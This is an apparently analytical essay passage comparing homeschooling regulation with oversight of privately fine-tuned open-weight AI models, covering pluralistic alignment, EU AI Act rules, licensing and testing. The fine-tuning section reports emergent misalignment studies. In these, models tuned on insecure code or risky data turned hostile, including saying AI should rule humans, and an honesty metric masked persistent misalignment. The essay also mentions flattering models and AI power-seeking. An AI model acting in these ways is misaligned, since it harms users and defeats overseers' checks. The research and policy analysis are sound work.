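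States also differ in ways unrelated to homeschooling, such as income and the quality of their public schools, and officials may not enforce the law as written. Comparing each state with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Dills did this for child safety in 2022, using figures from 1979 to 1989, when many states legalized homeschooling. In Hamlin's summary, she found no change in reports of child victimization but a slight rise in child homicide rates. Hamlin cautions that abuse may have become harder to detect once families could legally keep children at home. That would affect reports of abuse more than homicides, so the rise deserves a closer look. But Dills studied the effect of legalizing homeschooling, not of requiring registration or testing where it is already legal.

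Bhatt studied whether the same kind of law led more families to homeschool, not how their children fared. *Home Is Where the School Is*, a critical review from the International Center for Home Education Research, concludes that she found nothing.

There is no sound evidence on whether regulation improves homeschooled children's results. Hamlin reviewed the quantitative studies published since 2000 and found none whose design could establish cause. He suggests that researchers use records from states that require tests, and compare the same child's progress in years at home and years at school. This would remove many of the differences between families, but not the reason a child moved. New Hampshire, which dropped its yearly evaluation in 2026, would be an obvious place to compare results before and after a change of law, but its officials will now hear about fewer homeschooled children.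 Reich's argument that missing data is a reason to regulate applies here, at least to requiring a register and testing a sample of children.

### What researchers know about autonomy

Reich bases his case for a required curriculum on autonomy, the outcome researchers have measured least. Kunzman and Gaither found a few small studies. In one from 1992, homeschoolers scored higher on tests of autonomy and intrinsic motivation. In another, from 2005, they were more settled in their values than public school students, but Kunzman and Gaither point out that they may have thought hard about those values or never questioned them. A third study asked parents in two Christian homeschooling groups and 50 public school parents whether they wanted their children to decide for themselves what values to believe in. Homeschooling and public school parents gave similar answers, but the study didn't show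 whether they acted on them.

The most relevant large study is Jeremy Uecker's analysis of the National Study of Youth and Religion, which found that, among children of deeply religious parents, homeschooling made no statistical difference to how religious the children were. This counts against Sarajlic's view that homeschooling gives parents unusual power to reproduce their beliefs. It also counts against Reich's position, because if devout parents pass on their faith equally well when their children spend all day at school, a few required books or a community college class may not change much either. The Cardus figures do show belief rising with years of homeschooling, but Cheng and Watson adjusted only for whether a household was religious, and the families who homeschool longest may also be the most devout.

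How religious someone is does not show how autonomous she is, because a believer may have considered the alternatives and an unbeliever may have copied her friends. Measures of happiness have the same weakness. Cardus found that long-term homeschoolers were the most satisfied with their lives, and Hannah, who is content at eighteen, would probably answer the same way. But we would expect that answer both from a woman who examined her upbringing and kept it and from one who never thought to examine it. A survey could come closer to Reich's standard by asking adults whether they knew people at eighteen who lived differently, and whether they had the skills and contacts to join them.

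## How personalized and privately fine-tuned AI models acquire their values

Researchers struggle to trace a homeschooled child's convictions to their sources because years of lessons, meals and friendships all contributed. An AI model's values are easier to trace because people set or change them at about six points. "Values" here means regularities in a model's output, such as the advice it gives, the requests it refuses and the side its answers favor on a contested question. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it believes anything. Developers control the earliest points and users the latest. Fewer outsiders can see the results of decisions made closer to the user.

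### What the developer decides

A language model begins as billions of random numbers, called its parameters. In initial training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Nobody writes down any values at this stage, but the developer chooses the collection, and opinions that appear often in it influence the model's answers more than rare ones.

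Outsiders seldom see the data used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, to publish a summary of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty covers open-source models too, although they may be exempt from some other paperwork. The summary helps researchers a little, but it doesn't show which opinions the finished model will favor.

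Next, the developer trains the model toward a standard of good answers. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The developer decides what the raters should reward, and some companies publish their standard, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic does with the constitution for its Claude models. Anyone can compare these documents with the models' answers, but only the company knows exactly how it used its document in training.

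Taylor Sorensen, Jared Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, criticize the usual alignment method for fitting a model to the average preference and treating disagreement between people as noise. They cite studies in which models' answers often reflected the outlook of people who are male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. People with other outlooks then use a model shaped by other people's preferences.

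Many people can notice when a shared model's values go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse poor decisions. Users complained in public, and the company withdrew the update within days. If the same fault had developed in a model with one user, that user might have been pleased with it.

### What businesses and users add

A business that builds a service on a hosted model can write standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation. A bank might limit the model to questions about accounts, and a Catholic publisher might have it answer from the Church's point of view. These instructions don't change the model's parameters, so removing them restores its original behavior. The business and the company that hosts the model can read the instructions, but customers usually cannot.

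Users can add their own instructions, for example about tone or the beliefs that answers should assume. Many services also remember earlier conversations, so a woman who mentions her faith in March may get advice in June that assumes it. ChatGPT lets users read and delete its saved memories. Since 2025 it has also drawn on past conversations more broadly, so it is harder for users to tell which remark led to which answer. A user's friends and neighbors see none of this unless the user shows them.

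OpenAI and Anthropic both rank these instructions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a few of the company's own rules come first, then a business's instructions, then the user's, and nobody can override a rule from a higher level. Anthropic's constitution, rewritten in January 2026, has a similar order. Within Anthropic's limits, a business may restrict or extend what Claude does by default and let users do some of the same, but it may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Both policies give people much more freedom to choose a model's outlook than to get dangerous help from it. The companies can enforce these rules because the conversations take place on computers they control.

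### Fine-tuning with and without a host

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so its effects remain even when the user gives no instructions. A customer using a provider's fine-tuning service chooses examples of questions and good answers. The provider then continues the training on its own computers and runs the altered model for that customer. The provider can inspect both the examples and the altered model. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would use its moderation tools to look for unsafe training examples. The public sees neither the examples nor the model unless the customer offers the model to others.

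The owner of a private copy of an open-weight model controls all further training and use of that copy, and nobody else has to see the training examples, the altered model or its answers. Fine-tuning can weaken the developer's safeguards, sometimes without the owner intending it.

The developer's main legal tool at this point is the license. The research institute Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an open-weight model without restrictions, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 as one with restricted use. A developer can enforce a restriction against a company that sells a service based on its model, but it has no practical way to detect a breach on someone's laptop. The developer still influences a private copy through its initial training, which few people could afford to repeat. A private owner therefore modifies values that someone else chose, much as homeschooling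 parents start with a child who already speaks the language of her neighborhood.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues want models to represent diverse human values, and they formally define three ways to do so. Suppose, for example, that a user asks a model whether parents should have to register a homeschooled child.

A model with Overton pluralism gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Asked whether homeschooling families should have to register, such a model would present the case for a register, the case for leaving families alone, and perhaps the case for checking only when a child leaves school.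 Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model gives a false balance between strong and weak positions.

Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A model steered toward Moschella's natural-law view would start from the premise that parents' authority precedes the state's, while one steered toward Dwyer's view would consider only the child's interests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the perspective. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can reduce people to stereotypes, and that someone must decide which perspectives to disallow, with hate speech as one candidate.

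A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen group do. In the 1999 poll that Glanzer cites, 92 percent of respondents thought homeschoolers should take the tests that public school students must take. A model that matched those respondents would say yes about 92 times in 100. This is useful for a researcher trying out a survey but a bad way to give advice, because about eight users in 100 would get the opposite answer to the same question by chance.

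Sorensen and colleagues report evidence, some of it from their own experiments, that standard training toward human preferences may reduce distributional pluralism. The effect on Overton pluralism may be smaller. *Reflections and New Directions* mentions the view that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers usually include a few perspectives. Developers can also train for Overton pluralism directly. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with separate models for particular communities and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several defensible views without these additional models.

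These definitions can give users very different experiences. If a million people each steer a model toward their own beliefs, the million models together may represent society well, but each person hears only one outlook. They would all hear the main alternatives from an Overton-pluralistic model. A company can offer both by making the broad answer the default and letting users narrow it, though a user who narrows it on the first day may not see a broad answer again.

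### Why Kirk and colleagues want bounds

Sorensen and colleagues favor models that users can steer "within an acceptable range". A year earlier, in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues considered who should set such a range. They expected companies to adapt models to individual users' feedback and wanted rules in place before this became common.

Kirk and colleagues argue that when a small group of raters supplies the feedback, the resulting model reflects that group. Letting each user supply her own feedback gives more control to people whose preferences are lost in the average, and may make the model more useful to her. But her feedback records only what she likes. She may reward answers that make her dependent on the model or confirm a prejudice, and the model needs a lot of personal information to adapt to her. Personalization can also harm people who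 gave no feedback, for example through political polarization or malicious use. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a user's preferences should shape a model only within bounds that society sets.

One proposal sets out three tiers of restrictions and requirements for personalized models. Governments and international bodies would set the first, which would bind everyone. An organization that supplies a model, such as a school or a children's charity, could then add its own rules. Users could adapt the model to themselves within what the first two tiers allow.

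The argument is strongest for harm to others, since hardly anyone would allow a model that helps a user defraud people just because she likes it. It is harder to apply to a model that only confirms what its user already believes. A government that banned such models would have to decide which beliefs needed challenging, and an authoritarian government would be glad to do so. Kirk and colleagues admit that their framework would be difficult to implement and enforce. The middle tier also depends on an organization that can see what users do, as the host of a model can. No such organization oversees a private copy, so its owner has to follow the law but may never have it enforced against her.

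### What fine-tuning does to a model's answers

Whether private fine-tuning needs attention depends partly on how much it changes a model. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming examples in which the answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user. They then asked it open questions about unrelated subjects. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

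They also ran comparisons to find the cause. A model tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one tuned on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the flaws alone did not produce the effect, which seems to have come from examples in which the answer harmed an unsuspecting user. The 20 percent figure needs some caution, because the selected questions were good at bringing out the problem and the rate was lower on a broader set.

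*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later reported the effect in an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, after fine-tuning it on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a separate honesty test, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The misalignment rate is about twice what Betley and colleagues found, but the model, the training examples and the questions were all different, so the two figures do not show that one model is more vulnerable.

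The same researchers then tried to repair the model. They extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original version and added it to the altered model as it produced its answers. Two versions of this technique raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 percent, both above the original model's score. But 24.2 and 20.8 percent of the answers, respectively, were still misaligned. A developer who checked only the honesty score would have thought the repair had worked.

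*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) examines why fine-tuning makes a model's answers much worse on some questions than on others. The researchers found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model with better answers elsewhere, but found no strong example. If this holds up, people who fine-tune a model cannot count on a different schedule to avoid the problem. Testing the model before training might warn them, though the researchers describe some of the signals as only potential ones.

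All these experiments used training examples that were bad in some way, while most people who fine-tune a model use ordinary ones. The results still matter for private models, because an owner can give her copy values she did not choose and does not know about. She might use it only for programming or budgeting and never ask the questions that would reveal the change.

Other researchers have deliberately changed a model's political leanings. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of center. He then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on writing from left-leaning publications and authors, and separately on writing from right-leaning ones. Each fine-tuned model scored on the side he intended. Such tests ask for agreement with short statements, so the scores are weak evidence of the advice these models would give someone making a real decision.

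A model may not need fine-tuning to match one person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then giving a model each person's transcript and having it answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80 percent of her own answers, the model would get about 68 percent right. A long conversation history could give a memory feature similar material, although a user who asks for recipes reveals less about herself than someone in an interview.

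These studies show that a model can imitate a group or a person fairly well on a survey. Neither Rozado nor Park measured what happens to a person who talks every day to a model that shares her views. A model can also give the same answers as a person for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed an organization's own way of making decisions, and found that in one field, models that differed greatly on this measure made about equally accurate decisions. For example, two models could approve the same bank loans, one based on income and the other on neighborhood. An inspector who looked only at the decisions would miss the difference until the models disagreed about a new applicant.

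### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who is responsible after someone changes a model. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish the training summary. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Someone who modifies a model may take on these duties, but only if the change is large.

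The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Modifiers often cannot find out that number. In that case, the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

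Suppose a woman fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens (short pieces of text) each, or 3 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through her examples needs 6 × 70 billion × 3 million, or about 1.3 × 10^18 operations. She would need some 26,000 times as much training to reach the lower fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

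Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether someone has made a model more capable, but a poor guide to whether its values have changed. Betley and colleagues also used 6,000 examples, and Rozado moved a model from one side of politics to the other with far less training than the threshold requires. The test in the guidelines covers a change in values only where it raises the systemic risk. According to the European Commission, even a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the change and the new training data, not the whole model.

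The woman in the example would probably be outside these rules even with 26,000 times as much training. To be a provider, a person must place a model on the market, which the European Commission (2025) ties to supplying it to others in the course of a commercial activity. The AI Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users of AI systems. A company that never sells its model could still fall under the rules, because the Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that affect people's rights or are essential to a service for others.

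Responsibility for modifications below the threshold is unclear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must ensure that a small modification complies. They seem to leave the duty with the original provider, even though fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks. The provider of an open-weight model would then be responsible for private copies it has never seen. Few developers could meet that responsibility, and Orrick warns that the public documentation may go out of date.

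A separate rule depends on how people use an AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a person who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider, with heavier duties. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit decisions and education, and the duties will apply to them from December 2027. So an employer who tunes a model to rank job applicants might face more regulation than someone who completely changes a private model's politics, even if the employer used very little computing power.

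The one-third rule still appears to be current, since the European Commission's website still offered the July 2025 guidelines in late August 2026. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review compute thresholds that year, though the review may not cover the one-third rule. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes a newer FAQ on modified models from the Commission's AI Office, and lists both the size of the change and the modifier's operational control over the resulting system as factors that can shift responsibility. A test that considers control would fit the situation of someone with a private copy better than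 one that only counts computing operations.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Private fine-tuning matters more because people can do it with capable models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. In October 2025 Epoch had put the average lag at about three months.

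The average does not show how uncertain individual models' scores are. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap widely.

The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Public tests may make open models look better than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares private and public tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's average, that would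 make the lag nearly eight months. But some private testers may have relied on outside companies that ran the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

A lag of four to eight months matters for dangerous skills because it gives people time to prepare, but it matters much less for values. A model several months old can argue fluently for a religious or political outlook, and Rozado made his partisan models from GPT-3.5, which was already old when he published.

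An owner who wants privacy gives up more capability than the average lag suggests, because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. She can rent computers from a cloud company to run one, but then she depends on a host again, even if the host never looks at what she does. Otherwise she can use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

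## Which homeschooling arguments carry over to private AI models

The owner of a private copy of an open-weight model has about as much control over it as a homeschooling parent has over a child's lessons, and outsiders see just as little of what happens. No published work seems to compare the two cases directly, so the comparison has to combine philosophers' work on homeschooling with researchers' work on AI. It fails wherever an argument depends on the differences between a child and software.

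### Raising a model like a child

Some AI researchers already compare training a model to raising a child. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for building a model's skills first and adding values only afterward, which lets users easily get around the values. They propose rewriting the text used in initial training as the experiences of a single learner. For example, the model would train on an account by someone reading *Moby-Dick* that day instead of on the book's plain text. It would see simple definitions of honesty early and ethical dilemmas in journalism or medicine much later. They hope this would make skills and values too entangled to separate. They present the idea as an untested sketch and caution against relying too much on intuitions about children.

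They want something for a model close to what Reich fears for a child: early commitment, in a controlled setting, to one set of values that the learner cannot easily discard. Both positions can be right because a child has a claim to reconsider her upbringing, while the public has reason to want a machine whose limits stay in place. Anyone who thinks models may have interests of their own would object to this distinction. Fixed values are also a practical problem, whether or not models have interests, because developers make mistakes and would find it hard to correct such a model.

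The Federalist's *How Developers Are Making AI Your Kids Third Parent in the Classroom* (2026), a conservative opinion article, uses the same comparison between developers and parents as an accusation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had compared his company's method of teaching values to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens as an adult. The article replies that developers have cast themselves as the parents and left out the parents of actual children. This is unfair to Amodei, who was describing how to train a model, but it is a useful reminder that children also use these models.

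A homeschooling parent chooses lessons for a child, whereas the owner of a private AI model usually chooses them for herself. The arguments about homeschooling therefore apply very differently depending on whether she uses the model herself or gives it to her child.

### Autonomy when the user picks the teacher

An adult can switch models, delete the one she has or read a book that contradicts it. She usually already has the minimalist autonomy that Reich wants for children, so his reason for overriding a child's wishes does not apply to her. A law requiring her private model to present rival views would be like a law requiring her to keep certain books at home.

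There is still a problem if she does not know her model has come to agree with her. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) contrasts a profile that a person writes with one that a system learns from her behavior. A woman who asks for answers from a Catholic point of view is responsible for that outlook, but if the system infers it from months of conversation, nobody chose it and she may be unable to inspect it. The researchers recommend measuring how far such a profile can move a model's political position, so that people know what they are delegating.

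A hosted AI service that remembers its users may be more worrying for an adult's autonomy than a private copy of a model, although the private copy is further from public view. Someone who fine-tunes a model on sermons knows what she is trying to do, even if the training also has effects she did not intend. A hosting company could fix much of the problem by letting users read their profile and see the answer they would have received without it. A homeschooled girl cannot make that comparison, because she will never know what she would believe if she had gone to school.

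When the user is a child, Reich's argument applies in full, because her parents have chosen the teacher. Suppose the parents of Hannah, the imaginary girl raised within one outlook, fine-tune a tutor on the books in their house. Like her mother, the tutor could refute any outside book she had to read, but it could do so at any hour and for as long as she kept asking questions. But the tutor's initial training covered a large part of the web, and a little fine-tuning probably would not erase everything it learned there about other ways of life. Hannah might ask it something she would not dare to ask her mother and get a fair answer. Much would depend on how thoroughly her parents had trained it and whether they read her conversations.

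### Families who set a tutor's values

Researchers have begun to study homes where parents decide what values an AI tool teaches. The University of Notre Dame's *Researcher shows how AI can personalize learning for homeschooling families* describes Homeroom, a platform that runs on a large language model. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, who teaches technology ethics at Notre Dame, designed it with three co-authors and tried it with Muslim homeschooling families in the Toronto area between April and July 2025. Parents used it to write stories for their children's ethics lessons and to plan curricula that combined the family's heritage with standards for the child's age.

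The parents wanted to preview and edit everything before their children saw it. One would use the tool mainly because heritage stories are hard to find in libraries and expensive to keep buying. Another asked for stories about humility, meaning habits her children already knew, such as sitting on the floor to eat, but received moralizing narration. The researchers concluded that generic labels for values are not enough and that families need to define what a value looks like in their own household. An official reviewing a homeschool curriculum would have the same difficulty, since the official could tell little about what a child will learn from a lesson plan that lists "humility".

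Rifat answers the criticism that such tools build echo chambers by saying that personalization is already happening and that designers can make it bring communities together or drive them apart. Homeroom therefore included features that expose children to material from outside their own background. The university did not report results for these features or the number of families. The trial tested the platform's usability and overall effectiveness, and the published findings cover what parents wanted, not whether children became more curious about other people. If parents can edit every lesson, outside material probably reaches a child only when the parents allow it, whereas Reich wanted children to meet ideas their parents had not selected.

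Parents also asked for a tool that would generate portfolios of their children's work. This would save them time, but a state that assesses homeschooling through portfolios would learn less from ones a model helped assemble. An in-person examination, such as the one Poland will require, would avoid this problem.

Some parents distrust the companies that make AI tutors as much as they distrust schools. In The American Mind's *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, a conservative writer points out that a parent can inspect a textbook, while an AI tutor's behavior can change after further fine-tuning. The writer fears political control by the left, but a parent on the left could make the same complaint about a company run by conservatives. A private copy of a model avoids the problem because it changes only when its owner changes it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank,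 sees families' differing attitudes to AI as a reason for school choice, since a public school usually has one policy for everyone.

European law may not protect pupils at home from some uses of AI that it bans in school. Since February 2025 it has banned emotion recognition in education, with limited exceptions, according to Legal 500. A mother who used a private AI tutor to detect boredom in her son's face would probably fall outside the ban, because the AI Act largely exempts personal use.

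### Whether citizens need common ground

Gutmann wants children to practice arguing with people who disagree with them, and a model that reflects its user's views offers no such practice. But a private model takes up much less of an adult's life than school takes up of a child's. The adult has finished school and still has colleagues and neighbors. The argument for common schools is about forming citizens, so it applies to adults only if private models gradually replace the people those adults would otherwise argue with.

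Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that people need shared values to live together. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. They expect some disagreements to last, such as the one between Christians, who believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists, who deny it. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together. People who still disagree may obey a judge's ruling because they accept the procedure or because the state enforces it.

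They would apply this to AI by giving models more information about the situation they are used in, letting communities shape a model's norms within limits set by the wider society, updating those norms through feedback, and dividing authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The underlying model's developer would maintain the basic safety rules, and others would adapt the rest. This resembles Galston's defense of diversity above a civic minimum. A Catholic with a Catholic model and an atheist with a secular one can both accept the result of an election, but a model that told its user that every lost election was stolen would damage even this minimum.

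Leibo and colleagues also largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion, because they think standards of evidence vary between communities too. This makes their framework less helpful to a town deciding whether to close a school. If half the voters use models that put the school's deficit at $2 million and half use models that put it at $200,000, the town has to agree on the size of the deficit before it can decide. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. A shared standard of accuracy for AI models therefore seems easier to defend than a shared standard of values.

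Leibo and colleagues' framework also depends on other people noticing when someone breaks a norm. A private copy has no platform or app developer, and its only feedback may be the approval of a single user. Even Hannah's family has relatives and friends who might object. The framework therefore gives more support to a model that a community shapes, as Homeroom's users might with their shared lessons, than to one that a single person shapes.

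The models most people share are not neutral either. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) quotes a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues that found "highly concentrated political values" in large language models. Someone who leaves a shared model for a private one can make the same complaint as homeschooling parents who say that schools press children into one mold, and Sarajlic's charge of a double standard could also be made against her.

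Lubienski's worry about exit and voice carries over fairly well to private AI models. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users because many of them complained. People who can run and modify their own models may be unusually good at spotting such faults, but they have less reason to complain about a service they no longer use. Still, few people would propose banning private models to keep these critics using shared ones.

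### Harm to strangers

Bad homeschooling mainly puts the child at risk, whereas a private model can harm strangers, for example by helping its owner write fraudulent messages or break into computers. Merry and Karsten start from parents' liberty but accept harm to others as a reason to restrict it. The safety argument is therefore stronger for models than for homeschooling, at least for models capable of serious damage.

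The case for regulation is also stronger for models because they are easy to copy. A family's bad lessons affect its own children, but an owner who posts a modified model online may supply it to thousands of strangers and cannot recall it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers, too, lose control of a model once they publish its weights (its parameters). A strict rule for every homeschooling family is hard to justify if very few hide abuse, but a tiny share of model owners could still cause a great deal of harm.

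Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to worry less about one extreme danger, an AI system that tries to take power. The blog's author, who describes himself as neutral about open weights, estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, people would have that long to prepare, with more advanced models to help them. He also says that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe in this sense, so the closed models may not be safe either. Epoch's more recent average lag of four months would leave less time to prepare. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary fraud, for which an older model may be good enough.

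The safety argument supports limits on what a private model helps people do, and perhaps a check for the unintended hostility that Betley and colleagues produced by fine-tuning models on insecure code. It gives the state no reason to regulate the religious or political views a model expresses, since a model tuned on monarchist pamphlets does not endanger its owner's neighbors by favoring monarchy.

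One part of the safety case for schools also carries over. Teachers may notice an abused child, and a company that hosts a model may be able to notice a user who is planning violence or is in despair, but nobody monitors a private copy. Many adults, however, would not want a company to watch them, and they can speak to a doctor or a friend if they choose, whereas a ten-year-old shut in a house often cannot.

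### Ownership and privacy instead of parental authority

Moschella bases parents' authority on a duty of care, but the owner of a model has no such duty to a computer file and doesn't need one to justify her control over it. She can delete it or retrain it on a whim, and nobody can complain on its behalf. Ownership therefore gives her more power over the model than parents have over a child, but no special right to affect other people, just as a farmer may let an unlicensed teenager drive a truck across his own field but not on the highway.

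Companies have made a similar-sounding case for control. On July 24, 2026, a coalition published a letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), urging American policymakers to support open-weight models because anyone can inspect them, modify them, and run them on their own infrastructure. More than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter links such models to competition and institutional independence. These aims are reasonable but concern a company's freedom from its suppliers more than a person's freedom of thought.

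Privacy is a better counterpart to parental authority. A private model may hold even more intimate material than the dinner conversations in Kunzman's example, because an owner can fine-tune it on her diary or medical notes and use it to think through a divorce. Dill and Elliot, following Arendt, value the home as a place where people can think apart from the crowd. An adult alone with a private model has at least as good a claim to be left alone as a parent does, and arguably a better one, because nobody else's upbringing is at stake. If she gives the model to her daughter, she has to rely on her parental authority, and its limits apply.

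### Four instruments compared

According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), the latest American dispute over AI is less about what it can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. Governments could act at several points, and the table compares four policy instruments with the nearest rules for schooling.

| Instrument | Nearest rule for schooling | Intrusion on the person at home, compared with that rule | Burden of proof |
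|---|---|---|---|
| Registering modified models | Register of homeschooled children | Greater | On nobody, though the owner must report |
| Testing a copy | Yearly assessment | Less effort, less privacy | On the owner |
| Prior approval | Presumptive ban | Greater for an adult, who has no child to protect | On the owner |
| Rules on the original developer | Rules for textbook publishers | Much smaller | On the developer |

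Officials can keep a register of homeschooled children because each child has a name and a birth date, but a model's owner might make ten versions in a weekend and delete nine. Officials would have to decide which changes require registration, and the European threshold based on computing power would miss nearly all private fine-tuning. A register of children also need not record a family's beliefs, whereas an entry for a model tuned on gay fiction or Marxist economics could reveal a great deal about its owner. Connecticut's new law suggests a narrower approach. Under that law, officials check on a family mainly when a child leaves public school. A state could similarly ask for registration only when an owner publishes or sells a modified model, since the model can then affect strangers.

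ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in October China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, many of them related to AI, and required exporters to register such exports at once. ChinaTalk's writers think the government wants data before it decides what to license. Reich made a similar argument for registering homeschoolers, but the Chinese rule applies to exporters, not to people with a model on their laptop.

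Testing a copy of a model is in one way easier than testing a child, because a computer can ask it thousands of questions. If a modified model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a thousand, an examiner who asks 500 random questions has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer, but one who asks 3,000 has only about a 5 percent chance. Cheating is the harder problem, because an owner could submit an unmodified copy or retrain the model after the test, which parents cannot do with a child. To prevent this, officials would need continuing access to the owner's computer, which is far more intrusive than a yearly exam. Testing makes more sense for a model that is sold, because an examiner can buy the same version as the customers.

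Under prior approval, an owner would have to show that her model was safe before she could use it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests American licensing rules for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as templates for AI models. Such rules suit a company releasing a powerful new model. Applied to private modifications, they would require every owner to get approval first, as Bartholet wanted for homeschooling parents, but with no child whose interests could justify the requirement. They would also be hard to enforce when people modify models on their own laptops.

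In the United States, licensing would also raise a free speech question with no close parallel in the homeschooling cases. Rozenshtein (2024), in the Lawfare article *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Another Lawfare article treats language models as pure speech, so that a restriction would have to meet strict scrutiny. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would build speech protections into any licensing system anyway. That seems prudent, since a licensing office that could reject a model for its opinions would be worse than a curriculum reviewer who could reject a history book.

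Rules for a model's original developer don't interfere with people who run the model at home. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish its weights. The burden of proof would fall on a company with the money and staff to meet it, and the check would come before release, while the company still controls the model. Homeschooling has no good equivalent, because no single company supplies the starting point for every family's teaching.

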